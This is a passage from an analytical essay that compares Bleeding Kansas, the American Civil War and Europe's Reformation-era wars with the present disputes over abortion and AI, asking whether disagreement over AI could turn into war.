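- **1859.** The abolitionist John Brown and about twenty followers seized a federal armoury in Virginia, hoping to start a slave uprising. They failed, but they convinced many white Southerners that the North meant to destroy them.
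- **1860.** The Democrats split into Northern and Southern wings. Abraham Lincoln, a Republican, won the presidency without carrying a single slave state. In December South Carolina declared that it had left the Union.
- **1861.** Six more states followed. In April South Carolina's forces fired on Fort Sumter, a federal fort in Charleston harbour, Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen, and another four states joined the rebellion.

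Kansas is especially useful for the comparison with abortion because it also saw a campaign of violence. In *How Bloody Was Bleeding Kansas?*, Watts (1995) found 157 violent deaths in the sources for the territory between 1854 and 1861. He judged that 56 of them were mainly about slavery or politics, including 38 in 1856. The two sides killed in nearly equal numbers. Of the dead whose allegiance he could establish, 30 were proslavery and 24 were antislavery, not counting one soldier.

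These figures are well below what people believed at the time. An official commission guessed that more than 200 had died in little over a year, and one newspaper reported 15 dead at a battle in which nobody died. The Kansas Historical Society's *Willing to Die for Freedom* explains that newspapers in both North and South played up the violence, so readers a thousand miles away were reacting to more bloodshed than had actually occurred in Kansas.

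Watts also found that the killing was worst where proslavery and antislavery settlers lived side by side. Lawrence and Lecompton, each fairly uniform in its politics, had almost none, while the area between them had repeated killings. Mixing the camps therefore does not prevent a campaign of violence and may make one easier, because the targets are nearby.

The war began when state governments left the Union and the federal government refused to let them go. It did not grow directly out of these killings. Kansas had only two political killings in 1860, the year of Lincoln's election, and none in January 1861, before it became a state. Counting attacks on laboratories could therefore mislead anyone watching for a war over AI, since such attacks might multiply without a war following, or fade shortly before one.

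The best current estimate of Civil War deaths is 698,000, with a range of about 647,000 to 749,000. *New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records* (Barceló, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) compares how many men and women of military age went missing between censuses in wartime and in peacetime. Its range is above the traditional figure of 618,000 and below a 2011 estimate of about 750,000. In the core Confederate states, about 13 per cent of native-born white men and boys aged 5 to 44 in 1860 died because of the war, against about 5 per cent in the North.

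On these figures, the Civil War killed fewer than a million people and so was not a major war. But the method leaves out most deaths among Black civilians, many of whom died of disease after escaping slavery. The American population was also much smaller then, and the same death rate today would kill over seven million people.

### What was different about slavery

Slavery divided the country by region, while opponents of abortion live throughout it. Two national parties had once drawn support from both North and South, so their leaders had reason to avoid the subject of slavery. *Congress, Constituents, and Compromise in Antebellum America* describes these parties as growing ever more fragile until they disappeared in 1860. After that, Republicans and secessionists could each hold power without votes from the other region. South Carolina's delegates complained in their declaration of secession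 that "a geographical line has been drawn across the Union".

The South had also stopped people from arguing about slavery. Grodzins and Moss (2024) report in *The U.S. Secession Crisis as a Breakdown of Democracy* that by 1861 every slave state except Delaware had banned antislavery speech, in some cases on pain of death. When abolitionists mailed their literature to white Southerners in 1835, a crowd of 2,000 in Charleston watched it burn. Southern legislatures then demanded that Northern states outlaw abolitionist societies, but none did.

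Grodzins and Moss argue that this censorship led to war by hiding the South's weaknesses from its own leaders, who overestimated their chances. This is plausible, although leaders in countries with a free press have also started wars they lost. Censorship also kept white Southerners from hearing the case against slavery from people they trusted. Americans who disagree about abortion can still argue with each other almost anywhere.

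The abolitionists were mostly peaceful. The American Anti-Slavery Society had more than 100,000 members by 1838, and its leaders renounced violence and relied on "moral suasion". Their restraint did not prevent the war, because slavery's defenders started it. A movement's promise to remain peaceful is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, whether the movement opposes slavery, abortion or AI.

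About four million people were enslaved in 1860, and economic historians usually put their market value at around $3 billion, more than the country had invested in railways and factories combined. Protecting this wealth gave slavery's defenders a motive that has no real equivalent in the abortion dispute. The pattern of secession fits this explanation. South Carolina and Mississippi, the only two states where most people were enslaved, seceded first, while Delaware, where fewer than 2 per cent were enslaved, never did.

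State governments turned this motive into a war. They could call conventions, levy taxes and command militias, so the secessionists did not need to build an army from nothing, as armed anti-abortion activists would. South Carolina claimed "full power to levy war" in the closing lines of its declaration and soon had soldiers outside Fort Sumter. Northern governors likewise supplied regiments within days of Lincoln's call.

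Lincoln had promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed. Weingast argues that the South still seceded rather than wait for the next election because the promise could not bind Lincoln's successors. Immigration was increasing the North's population, and without new slave states the South would fall further behind in the Senate as well as the House. Slaveholders feared becoming a permanent minority that depended on the goodwill of people who thought slavery wrong. Scholars call this a commitment problem, because one side cannot be trusted to keep a bargain once it grows stronger.

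This explains more than moral outrage can, but it doesn't explain why the South waited ten years to secede after losing its equality in the Senate in 1850. Part of the reason may be that its leaders still hoped to gain Kansas and had sympathetic presidents throughout the 1850s. On that view, the South went to war only when it lost hope of recovering its position.

Historians also disagree about whether the Civil War was avoidable. Some think the economies and beliefs of North and South had grown so far apart that war was almost certain. Others blame politicians who exploited the quarrel for short-term gain and might have compromised. If the second group is right, even a dispute with regional armies and vast wealth at stake could have ended without war, and the conflict over slavery is evidence only that such disputes are dangerous.

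### The conditions compared

Varying state laws and an opposition that mostly renounces violence clearly matter less than other conditions in the abortion dispute, since the dispute over slavery had both and still led to war. The more important differences seem to be that, over slavery, governments with armed forces took opposite sides and one side stopped believing it could recover through politics. The dispute over AI is harder to classify on both points than the disputes over slavery or abortion.

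| Condition | Abortion in the United States | Slavery in 1860 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the two sides live | Mixed together in every state | In separate regions | Mixed together within countries. **Uncertain** whether whole countries will take opposite sides |
| Armed force | Neither side has any | State governments and militias on both sides | Neither side has any inside a country. States have armies, but it is **uncertain** whether any would fight over AI |
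| Another chance for the loser | Yes, in courts and elections | Slaveholders had stopped expecting one | **Uncertain**. Courts and elections are open, but some opponents think that a loss would be final |
| Different laws in different places | Yes, with growing disputes over pills sent by post | Yes, until disputes over runaways and new territories | Possible, but a local ban would not protect people from a dangerous system built elsewhere. **Uncertain** how many people fear this |
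| Attitude of the main organisations to violence | The largest ones disown it | Most abolitionists renounced it, but Southern governments prepared to fight | The best-known groups campaign lawfully. **Uncertain** how long this will last |
| What people stand to lose | For opponents, mostly other people's lives. For defenders, control over their own bodies | For slaveholders, their own wealth and power | For opponents, possibly their own lives. For supporters, large investments. **Uncertain** how many people feel this strongly |
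| Freedom to argue with the other side | Almost everywhere | Largely suppressed in the South | Wide in democracies. **Uncertain** elsewhere |

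## How religious division became war in Europe, 1546 to 1648

The dispute over American slavery led to war once governments with soldiers had taken opposite sides. The same happened over religion in early modern Europe, in several countries and for much longer. In 1517 almost everyone in western and central Europe belonged to one church. Over the next 131 years Catholics and Protestants fought in Germany, France, the Netherlands and elsewhere, and two of these conflicts probably killed more than a million people each. The first large war between Protestant and Catholic princes began nearly thirty years after the first protest. By then, what had started as a quarrel among theologians also involved land, alliances and armies.

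### What the Reformation divided

The Catholic Church, led by the pope in Rome, taught that Christians reached heaven with the help of its priests and seven sacraments, rites such as baptism and communion. It also sold indulgences, which buyers expected to shorten a soul's time in purgatory, the place of suffering between death and heaven. In October 1517 Martin Luther, a monk who taught theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, attacked this trade in a list of 95 theses. He later argued that God saves people through faith alone and that the Bible has more authority than the pope. He kept only two of the sacraments. If he was right, monks and nuns served no religious purpose, and priests mattered far less than the Church taught.

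In 1521 the pope expelled Luther from the church, and the Holy Roman Emperor, Charles V, declared him an outlaw. Charles had trouble enforcing the order because the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe, was a loose federation of about 300 principalities, bishoprics and self-governing cities. Luther's own prince hid him in a castle.

Over the following decades Luther's followers and opponents formed separate confessions, or organised churches with their own creeds. Lutherans prevailed in Scandinavia and much of northern Germany. Calvinists, who followed the French reformer John Calvin in Geneva, were strongest in Scotland, the Netherlands, parts of France and a few German states. Both groups were Protestant, but they disagreed on questions such as whether Christ was physically present in the bread and wine of communion, and Lutheran princes often refused to help Calvinist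 ones.

Many people on each side believed that a false preacher could send their children to hell, which made toleration look cruel. Toleration was also difficult in practice because the church ran schools, hospitals and the courts that dealt with marriage, collected a tax of roughly a tenth of the harvest, and owned a great deal of land. When a town changed its confession, somebody had to decide who owned the church building, chose the priest and received the rent. People could not settle these questions by each following their own conscience.

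### How a quarrel about doctrine acquired armies

Luther's ideas spread quickly because printing was cheap. By a common estimate, printers sold more than 300,000 copies of his writings between 1517 and 1520. Most Germans could not read, so many heard the new teaching from preachers. In some cities, preachers won over enough citizens that the council abolished the Catholic mass. Charles banned Luther's books, but he could not close every press in a federation of 300 governments.

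Popular support was not enough to win a war, however. In 1524 and 1525 peasants across southern and central Germany rose against their lords, justifying their demands partly in language they took from Luther. They had little cavalry or artillery and almost no support from princes, and the lords' armies killed up to 100,000 of them. Luther urged the princes to crush the revolt. From then on, the Reformation in Germany depended mainly on rulers and city councils.

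Some rulers adopted the new faith out of conviction. John Frederick of Saxony later lost much of his land and spent five years in captivity, but never gave it up. But rulers could also become much richer by converting. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) tracked 3,094 German monasteries. Until 1517, the number near the average town was steady, both in places that later became Protestant and in places that stayed Catholic. By 1600, it had fallen by more than two-thirds around towns with Protestant lords and by considerably less around towns with Catholic ones.

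A great deal of property was at stake. Before the Reformation, the church controlled about a third of the farmland in the duchy of Württemberg. Protestant theologians at first wanted the confiscated property to pay for pastors, schools and poor relief. Some of it did, but Cantoni and colleagues found signs that lords had enriched themselves in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories they examined. The count of East Frisia turned one monastery into a summer residence. In Hesse, 40 per cent of monastic wealth went to the ruler, and by 1565 monastery lands supplied a seventh of the state's revenue.

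Protestant princes now stood to lose the property they had taken from the Catholic Church if Catholicism returned. The Church sued for it in the Empire's highest court, and a purge of Protestant jurists there made the Church likely to win. In the winter of 1530–31, a group of Lutheran princes and cities formed a military alliance, the Schmalkaldic League, partly to keep what they had taken. Cantoni and colleagues point out that the League's official position paper of 1540 dealt with property before doctrine. That order does not prove that the princes cared more about land. Electoral Saxony, one of the League's two leading members, is one of the two territories where the economists found no clear enrichment of the ruler. But land made the quarrel harder to drop, because even a prince who lost his enthusiasm for Luther would want to keep it.

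Lords built palaces and administrative offices with the new wealth, and the same study found no shift toward barracks or arsenals before 1600. But rulers had little need of barracks, because they hired soldiers when they wanted to fight. According to the Forschungsstelle "Westfälischer Friede", a German research centre on the Peace of Westphalia, commanders recruited men for a campaign and paid them off afterwards. The soldiers then wandered from country to country looking for another employer. The emperor had no permanent army strong enough to stop a prince from hiring them. Like the secessionist states in America, a German prince already had the means to fight. He had taxes, fortresses and a ready supply of experienced soldiers.

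Each camp could also look for help abroad. The kings of France were Catholic, but they encouraged the German Protestants because they were rivals of Charles's family, the Habsburgs, and wanted the emperor weak. Foreign enemies also delayed the war. In 1532 Charles gave the League a truce because he needed Protestant help against the Ottoman Empire, whose army had besieged Vienna three years earlier.

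### The Schmalkaldic War and the Peace of Augsburg

Charles made peace with France in 1544 and a truce with the Ottomans in 1545, which left him free to fight the League. He got money and troops from the pope, and he won over Maurice of Saxony, a Lutheran duke who wanted the lands and title of his cousin John Frederick, one of the seven electors who chose the emperor. Charles announced that he was punishing John Frederick and Philip of Hesse for driving a Catholic duke out of Brunswick in 1542. He avoided calling the campaign a war of religion, which made it easier for Lutherans such as Maurice to fight on his side.

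The League's leaders met on 4 July 1546. They expected the emperor to raise the larger army eventually, but they could assemble theirs sooner, so they decided to attack before he was ready. This was a preventive war of the kind de Garis expects from his Terrans, and it went badly. The League put about 50,000 men in the field, but its commanders could not agree to block the Alpine passes against Charles's Italian troops, or to attack his camp while he was still weak. By autumn Charles had about as many soldiers as the League. Maurice then invaded the territory of his cousin John Frederick, who marched home to defend it. On 24 April 1547 Charles captured John Frederick at Mühlberg on the Elbe.

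No reliable death toll exists for the war. Accounts of Mühlberg put the League's losses in the thousands and the emperor's at about fifty. The fighting certainly crossed the threshold for a war, but it lasted less than a year and caused far fewer than a million deaths.

Charles could not make use of his victory. In 1548 he ordered Protestants to return to most Catholic practices, although he let their clergy stay married. The cities of Magdeburg and Bremen refused. In 1552 Maurice, who now had his cousin's title, changed sides and attacked the emperor. Henry II of France supported him and received three border cities in return. Charles had to flee. Too many princes had become Lutheran for him to convert them all back, and few princes of either confession wanted an emperor strong enough to try.

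The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disliked the choice could sell their property and leave. Protestant rulers kept the church land they had taken by 1552. These terms gave the people with armies most of what they wanted, although they left individuals very little freedom.

### France, 1562 to 1598

In France, war began under a weak crown rather than a strong emperor. King Henry II died of a jousting wound in 1559, when his eldest sons were still boys, and great noble families competed to control them. The Guise family led the strict Catholics, while the prince of Condé and Admiral Gaspard de Coligny led the Huguenots, the French Calvinists. Huguenots made up only about a tenth of the population but a much larger share of the nobility, and nobles brought castles, tenants and military experience. Congregations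 in the south-west had already begun to appoint captains and raise troops through the network that organised their worship.

The boys' mother, Catherine de' Medici, tried to prevent a war. In January 1562 her government allowed Huguenots to worship publicly outside town walls. On 1 March the duke of Guise came upon a Huguenot service in a barn at Vassy, and his men killed about fifty people. A month later Condé seized Orléans. Elizabeth I of England sent him money and soldiers in exchange for the port of Le Havre, and German Protestants sent cavalry. Philip II of Spain helped the Catholics.

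France went through eight wars in 36 years. The truces between them usually failed in the same way. The crown granted the Huguenots limited rights of worship, local Catholics and judges obstructed those rights, and both sides rearmed. The peace of March 1568 lasted about six months.

The worst collapse of trust came in 1572. On 18 August the king's sister married the Huguenot leader Henry of Navarre in Paris. The court intended the wedding to seal a peace. Four days later a gunman wounded Coligny. The king and his council apparently feared that the Huguenot nobles in the city would take revenge, and decided to kill the leaders first. The killing began early on 24 August, St Bartholomew's Day, and ordinary Parisians joined in. Two or three thousand people died in Paris and thousands more in about a dozen other cities. Estimates of the total range from about 5,000 to 30,000. As in Kansas, many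 killers lived close to their victims, often in the same streets.

Many Huguenots converted or fled after the massacre. Those who held out in the south no longer trusted royal promises unless they had their own walls and garrisons.

In 1584 the death of Henry III's last brother made the Protestant Henry of Navarre heir to the French throne. Strict Catholics expected a Protestant king to suppress their worship, as Elizabeth had done in England. Rather than wait, the Guises revived an armed Catholic League and signed a treaty with Spain, which paid part of the League's costs. After a friar assassinated Henry III in 1589, Navarre claimed the crown as Henry IV. He besieged Paris in 1590, and tens of thousands of people probably died there, mostly of hunger, but the city held out. In 1593 he became a Catholic, and Paris opened its gates to him the next year.

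The usual estimate is that the French wars killed two to four million people, mainly through famine and disease. The figure is rough because France had no census. But even one million deaths would make the eight wars a major war, if they are counted as one.

Henry issued the Edict of Nantes in April 1598. It allowed Huguenots to worship in the places where they had recently done so and on many nobles' estates. It also opened public office to them and set up special courts with judges from both confessions. Separate royal warrants let them hold well over a hundred fortified towns and castles for eight years, with the king paying part of the cost of the garrisons. The crown later extended this term.

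These strongholds gave the Huguenots some assurance that the next king would keep Henry's word, but they also gave that king a reason to attack. Henry's son Louis XIII fought the Huguenots in several campaigns between 1621 and 1629. His siege of La Rochelle, their main port, killed most of the city's people. Under the peace of 1629, the Huguenots lost their fortified towns but kept the right to worship, which Louis XIV abolished in 1685. By then they could no longer resist, and perhaps 200,000 of them left the country. The edict had kept their worship legal for 87 years, a considerable achievement after 36 years of war, but once they lost the strongholds, its survival depended on the king.

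### The long peace in the Empire

The Holy Roman Empire had no general war over religion from 1555 to 1618, most of this period, although its confessions were hostile and it had hundreds of governments. Unlike the two sides in the abortion dispute, the confessions could raise armies, because many princes could hire troops. The division deepened during those years, as each confession trained its own clergy and taught children its own catechism.

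The settlement probably lasted for several reasons. Most rulers already controlled religion in their own lands, and a new war would have put that at risk. The emperors after Charles V made little attempt to overturn the settlement, partly because they needed Protestant taxes to fight the Ottomans. Princes could also take their disputes over church property to the imperial courts.

Other rulers also tended to stay out of local fights. In 1583 the archbishop of Cologne, one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, turned Calvinist and tried to keep his office. If he had succeeded, Protestants would have held four of the seven votes. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out in a war that lasted until 1588, but the Lutheran electors would not fight for a Calvinist, and the war did not spread.

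The Augsburg settlement had serious gaps. It gave no legal standing to Calvinism, which spread after 1555 to several German states, including the Palatinate, an electorate on the Rhine. It also required any prince-bishop who became Protestant to give up his office and lands. Protestants said they had never agreed to this clause, and they took over a number of northern bishoprics. The diet, the Empire's assembly, could not settle such cases by a vote, because Catholics held the majority and Protestants refused to let a majority decide questions of religion. By the early seventeenth century, quarrels over monasteries had also paralysed part of the court system.

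Small incidents now had large effects. In 1606 Lutherans in the city of Donauwörth blocked a Catholic procession. The emperor let Duke Maximilian of Bavaria occupy the city, and Maximilian made it Catholic. At the diet of 1608, the Habsburg Archduke Ferdinand of Austria demanded the return of all the property that Protestants had taken from the church since 1555, and the meeting broke up without agreement. Some Protestant rulers formed an armed Protestant Union that year, and Maximilian replied with a Catholic League in 1609. Even then, almost ten years passed without a general war. A dispute over the duchy of Jülich drew in both alliances and several foreign powers but ended in partition in 1614.

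### From Prague to a European war

The Thirty Years' War began in Bohemia, which covered much of today's Czech Republic. Most of its nobles were Protestant, but its king was a Catholic Habsburg. In 1617 the Bohemian assembly accepted Archduke Ferdinand as the next king. He confirmed the Protestants' right to worship, but they had good reason to doubt him because he had already stamped out Protestantism in Styria, his Austrian duchy. Several property rulings then favoured the Catholic Church. On 23 May 1618, Protestant nobles threw two of Ferdinand's representatives and their secretary out of a window at Prague Castle. All three survived. The rebels then set up their own government.

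In August 1619 the rebels deposed Ferdinand and offered the crown to Frederick V, the Calvinist elector of the Palatinate. The king of Bohemia was also an elector, so a Protestant king would have given Protestants a majority among the electors, as a Protestant archbishop of Cologne would have done. Within days the electors chose Ferdinand as emperor, and Frederick could no longer take Bohemia without fighting him. Frederick accepted the crown, although most of his advisers told him to refuse.

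Frederick received much less help than he had hoped for. The Dutch, themselves rebels against Spain, sent money and weapons, but the Protestant Union declared itself neutral in July 1620. The Lutheran elector of Saxony joined Ferdinand in return for territory and a guarantee of Lutheran worship in Bohemia. That November a Catholic army, much of it in Maximilian's pay, crushed the rebels at White Mountain, just outside Prague, and Frederick fled. The war could have ended there, two and a half years after the revolt began.

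The fighting continued after Ferdinand's victory because he had promised Maximilian of Bavaria Frederick's title as elector and part of Frederick's land in exchange for help. Spain had its own reasons to occupy the Palatinate, since its soldiers marched along the Rhine to fight the Dutch and its truce with them ran out in 1621. By November 1622 Spanish and imperial troops held nearly all of Frederick's territory. When Ferdinand gave Maximilian the title in 1623, he alarmed Protestant princes who had so far refused to support the revolt. Many had stayed out because they objected to deposing a lawful king, and they had the same objection to deposing an elector.

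Christian IV of Denmark intervened in 1625. He was a Lutheran, but he was also a German prince who wanted to control the bishoprics and river trade of northern Germany. The Dutch and English promised him subsidies but paid few of them. Ferdinand turned to Albrecht von Wallenstein, a military contractor who fed his troops by extorting money from the places they occupied, whether friendly or hostile. Catholic forces routed the Danes at Lutter in 1626, and by the end of 1627 Wallenstein had occupied the Danish mainland. Christian made peace in 1629 and abandoned his German allies.

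Ferdinand had a second chance to stop, but in March 1629 he issued the Edict of Restitution, which ordered Protestants to return all the church land they had taken since the cut-off date in the Augsburg settlement. The edict would have changed almost every border in northern and central Germany, and it denied Calvinism any right to exist. Princes who had stayed loyal to the emperor, such as the elector of Saxony, now had reason to fear losing land their families had held for decades.

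Gustavus Adolphus, the Lutheran king of Sweden, landed on the Baltic coast in the summer of 1630 with nearly 18,000 men. He wanted to protect German Protestants and to control the Baltic trade, and he probably could not have said which mattered more. Hardly any German princes joined him at first. In January 1631 Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of Catholic France, agreed to pay Sweden 400,000 thalers a year, because Habsburg territory bordered France on several sides. In May imperial troops stormed and burned Magdeburg, a Protestant city allied with Sweden, and about 20,000 people died. Brandenburg and Saxony then joined Gustavus, although Brandenburg did so under the threat of Swedish guns. He destroyed the main imperial army at Breitenfeld in September and invaded Bavaria the next spring. He died in battle at Lützen in November 1632, but Sweden's chancellor continued the war.

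In September 1634 a Spanish and imperial army defeated the Swedes so badly at Nördlingen that they lost southern Germany. The next May, Ferdinand gave up the Edict of Restitution and made peace with Saxony at Prague, and most other German Protestant rulers soon accepted the terms. The Germans' religious quarrel was now fairly close to a settlement, but France, whose government was led by a cardinal, could not accept a Habsburg victory. It declared war on Spain that same month and paid new subsidies to keep the Lutheran Swedish army in Germany. The fighting lasted another thirteen years.

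Historians disagree about how much of the war was over religion, but how it grew is fairly clear. Ferdinand came close to winning in 1620, 1629 and 1634, and each time his demands or his growing strength brought in a more powerful enemy. Most of the deaths came after 1630, so without Sweden and France the revolt in Bohemia would probably have remained a regional war.

### How many people died

Most of the dead in the Thirty Years' War were civilians. The usual estimates of their number rest largely on work by Günther Franz, a German historian who collected local population studies and published his results in 1940.

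| Estimate | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent in the countryside, 33 per cent in the cities | Franz's figures for the fall in Germany's population | Includes emigration and missing births, and may draw too heavily on the worst-hit places |
| 15 to 20 per cent | The same fall, according to later writers who distrusted Franz | Rests on no new data |
| About one-third | The fall in population within the borders of present-day Germany | Leaves out Bohemia and other parts of the Empire |
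| 4.5 to 8 million | Deaths from fighting, hunger and disease | Depends on uncertain population figures |

Franz's work deserves suspicion because stories of innocent Germans suffering at foreign hands suited the Nazi regime he served. *The Myth of the All-Destructive War* (Lederer, 2011) describes how Franz joined the Nazi party in 1933, rose to captain in the SS and worked for the regime as a historian. Lederer nevertheless accepts that Franz used solid sources. Lederer also stresses that the war's damage was uneven. Hamburg was almost untouched and prospered by supplying weapons to both sides.

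Outram (2001) defends the higher estimates in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare and the Military Mortality Crises*. Germany had perhaps 15 million people in 1618, so Franz's percentages imply a loss of almost six million. Outram found no independent evidence for the popular figure of 15 to 20 per cent. He also cites a study of 807 parish registers that found losses on the scale Franz described, using records of burials rather than taxpayers. This is good evidence that Franz did not invent the catastrophe, although it cannot confirm his exact percentages. A more recent article, *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, gives a loss of roughly one-third.

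Soldiers killed few of these people directly. Outram calculates that deaths in battle made up no more than about 5 per cent of the population loss. In the Bavarian town of Landsberg, the parish registers for 1632 and 1633 list 30 civilians murdered by Swedish soldiers. In surviving local records from the war, plague accounts for about 64 per cent of civilian deaths, hunger for 12 per cent and military action for 3 per cent. *The Demographic Impact of Early Modern Warfare* (2016) makes the same point about other long land wars of the period. On most estimates, well under a million people died in battle in the Thirty Years' War.

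Plague and famine also struck Europe in peacetime, so the war did not cause all of these deaths. Bad weather ruined harvests in the 1630s, which would have brought hunger even without the war. But unpaid armies took food and animals from the same villages year after year and spread disease as they moved. Refugees crowded into walled towns, where infections spread quickly. Outram concludes that the war caused a large part of the mortality. The timing supports this conclusion, since nearly half of Germany's population loss came between 1630 and 1635, when the armies were largest.

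### The Peace of Westphalia

The Peace of Westphalia ended the war on 24 October 1648, after years of talks in Münster and Osnabrück. Lederer, like other historians, attributes the peace to exhaustion, since no major power had suffered total defeat. But exhaustion does not explain why the religious settlement held after the armies had recovered.

The Peace of Westphalia held largely because it took away what rulers had fought to win. It gave church property and the right of public worship to whichever confession had held them in 1624. Protestants had wanted 1618, before their defeats, and Catholics had wanted a year after the emperor's victories, so the date was a compromise. A ruler who changed his confession could no longer make his subjects follow him, so a conversion or an inheritance no longer moved a whole territory from one camp to the other. Calvinists gained the same legal standing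 as Lutherans.

The treaty also required Catholic and Protestant members of the diet to meet separately on religious matters, and both groups had to agree before a decision could pass. Catholics could therefore no longer use their majority to win back what they had lost, and Protestants had less reason to walk out.

The Westphalian terms were also better enforced than the Huguenots' protections, which had depended on a French king who could change his mind. The treaty bound the emperor as well as the princes, several princes on each side had armies, and France and Sweden had a right to intervene if anyone broke it. The arrangement worked for churches that mostly wanted to keep what they had, but it might work much less well for a fast-changing technology.

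Some people gained little or nothing from the Peace of Westphalia. The Habsburgs kept the power to suppress Protestantism in Bohemia and most of Austria, and many exiles never went home. The pope condemned the treaty for giving away church property, but the Catholic powers ignored him. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered his Protestant subjects to leave, and about 20,000 did.

None of this started another religious war in Germany. When the elector of Saxony, Luther's homeland, converted to Catholicism in 1697 to become king of Poland, his subjects remained Lutheran and his neighbours did not go to war with him.

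## How much belief contributes to war

If the princes of early modern Europe would have fought over land and thrones whatever their religious beliefs, their wars are a poor guide to a quarrel over AI. People were already arguing about how much religion caused the wars while they were being fought. Benedict recounts in *Were the French Wars of Religion Really Wars of Religion?* (2016) that by 1581 one Catholic historian had blamed the French wars partly on the rivalries of great nobles. A Protestant historian thought "human and divine passions" were too mixed to tell which was the cause.

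Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different effects as one. Belief may start a war, make it longer or deadlier, or decide who joins which side. Evidence for one effect is often weak evidence for the others. For instance, the French subsidy to Lutheran Sweden in 1631 shows much about how Cardinal Richelieu chose his allies, but very little about why Bohemia's Protestant nobles had revolted in 1618.

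### Crowds and neighbours

The best evidence that religion itself moved people to kill comes from French crowds, whose members were not competing for the throne. In *The Rites of Violence*, Davis (1973) compared Catholic and Protestant accounts of the riots of the 1560s and early 1570s, giving particular weight to what each side admitted about itself. Most of the violence broke out during worship or in places where one or both groups worshipped. In Toulouse, a Protestant carpenter tried to bury his Catholic wife by the Protestant rite. A Catholic crowd seized the body and buried it, the Protestants dug it up, and a street battle followed.

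The crowds also chose targets that fitted their beliefs. Protestants thought Catholic worship was idolatry, so they mostly smashed statues and attacked priests. Catholics were more inclined to see Protestants themselves as a source of pollution, and they killed far more ordinary people.

Other historians had blamed the riots on hunger or class hatred, but Davis found little support for either. Toulouse had religious riots in early 1562, when grain cost no more than in the previous two years, but none in the spring of 1557, when food was scarce. The massacres of 1572 were not mainly a rising of the poor against the rich, since about half of the 678 male victims named in the lists she collected from seven cities were artisans. Most of these names come from a Protestant book of martyrs, which is not a neutral source. But its compiler was more likely to miss a poor victim than a famous one, so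 the true share of artisans was probably higher. Davis thought religion and class were more likely to coincide when peasants took up arms.

Holt (2026), in *Why do people kill for their religion?*, also treats religion as central to the wars. Catholics saw Calvinism as a threat to their community and their salvation, he writes, and Protestants would not accept peace terms that confined their worship to a few places. But he does not think people killed each other over fine points of doctrine. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Wars of Decontamination*, he describes sixteenth-century religion as "a body of believers" rather than a body of beliefs. On his view, disagreement about AI would become comparable only if each side became a community whose members felt endangered by the other's presence.

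Belief cannot be the whole explanation, because similar beliefs had different results elsewhere. Calvinists in the Netherlands smashed images too, but ordinary Catholics there did not respond with massacres, as French Catholics did. Benedict suggests several reasons. French kings swore at their coronation to keep the realm free of heresy, and many Catholics thought the realm's prosperity depended on this. Catholic clergy in France also began publishing attacks on Protestantism in everyday language much earlier than clergy in the Netherlands did. And France had a series of very young kings just as the end of its wars in Italy had left a warlike nobility without a war to fight.

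### Catholics and Protestants on the same side

The theologian William Cavanaugh thinks the phrase "wars of religion" is misleading. His *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009) lists more than forty cases in which the sides did not divide between Catholics and Protestants as expected, some of which he had described in *A Fire Strong Enough to Consume the House* (1995). In 1527 soldiers of the Catholic emperor Charles V sacked Rome, the pope's city. When Lutheran princes attacked Charles in 1552, the Catholic princes of Germany stayed neutral. By 1576 Catholic and Protestant nobles in France were in revolt against their Catholic king.

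Cavanaugh argues that people at the time did not separate religion from politics as modern people do. He does not claim that their religious motives were a pretence, but he argues that the wars were largely about the growth of the state at the church's expense. This helps explain which rulers left the Catholic Church. Agreements with the pope had already given the kings of France and Spain wide control over church appointments, so they had little to gain by leaving. Rulers in England, Scandinavia and much of Germany had no such agreements, and many of them broke with Rome.

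Cavanaugh's list of exceptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because he would also need to count the alliances that did follow religious lines. Benedict calls his argument "stimulating but misguided" and shows that French people in the 1560s regularly used the word "religion" for the two rival churches. In the Centre for Public Christianity's *On the "wars of religion"*, Cavanaugh guesses that the label "wars of religion" dates from the late eighteenth or early nineteenth century, but Benedict found a Catholic nobleman using it in 1593.

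They also differ over Charles V's war against the Lutheran princes in 1546 and 1547. Cavanaugh describes it as an attempt to strengthen the emperor's authority rather than an act of religious zeal. Charles said publicly that he was punishing lawbreakers, but he told his sister in a private letter that he meant to roll back Protestantism. He may well have had both political and religious goals, but the letter is better evidence of his motives than a public statement aimed partly at Lutheran allies.

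The European precedent remains relevant to AI even if Cavanaugh is right. He holds that secular ideologies can be as absolute and violent as religious ones, which would make the precedent easier to apply to a dispute about technology. In an essay from Baylor University (2024), he cites estimates of 21 to 70 million deaths under Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge. Most of those people died in famines, camps and executions rather than in battle, so the figures are evidence that secular beliefs can lead to deaths on an enormous scale, but not that they start wars.

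### Constitutions and networks

Peter Wilson takes a middle position in *Europe's Tragedy* (2009), his history of the Thirty Years' War. He sees the war mainly as a struggle over the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire. Religion was part of that struggle because the Empire's laws gave land, offices and votes to particular confessions, so a quarrel over a bishopric was both a legal and a religious dispute. Wilson also distinguishes between militants, who believed God had called them to fight, and a larger group of moderates, who wanted their church to prevail but would not sacrifice everything for it. He points out that people at the time usually spoke of imperial, Bavarian or Swedish troops rather than Catholic or Protestant ones.

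In *The Struggle for Power in Early Modern Europe* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon describes how dynasties such as the Habsburgs ruled many separate territories, each with its own laws and bargain with the ruler. When one territory rebelled, the others had little reason to help, so the ruler could deal with revolts one at a time. Protestantism gave people in different provinces and social classes a common cause, along with sympathisers abroad. It also made it harder for a ruler to promise toleration in one place and strict orthodoxy in another. Nexon gives less weight to what Protestants believed than to the networks their belief created.

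These accounts conflict less than their authors sometimes suggest, because each is strongest on different facts.

| Fact | Best explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Artisans killed other artisans in 1572 | Davis and Holt | The victims had little power or wealth, but their neighbours thought that heresy endangered the whole town |
| Catholic France paid for a Lutheran army | Cavanaugh | The French government cared more about weakening the Habsburgs than about the Catholic cause |
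| The Empire had no general war over religion from 1555 to 1618 | Wilson | The confessions stayed hostile throughout, but war came only after the courts and the assembly had stopped settling their disputes |
| German Calvinist princes sent troops to France | Nexon | A shared confession linked people who had different rulers and little other reason to help each other |

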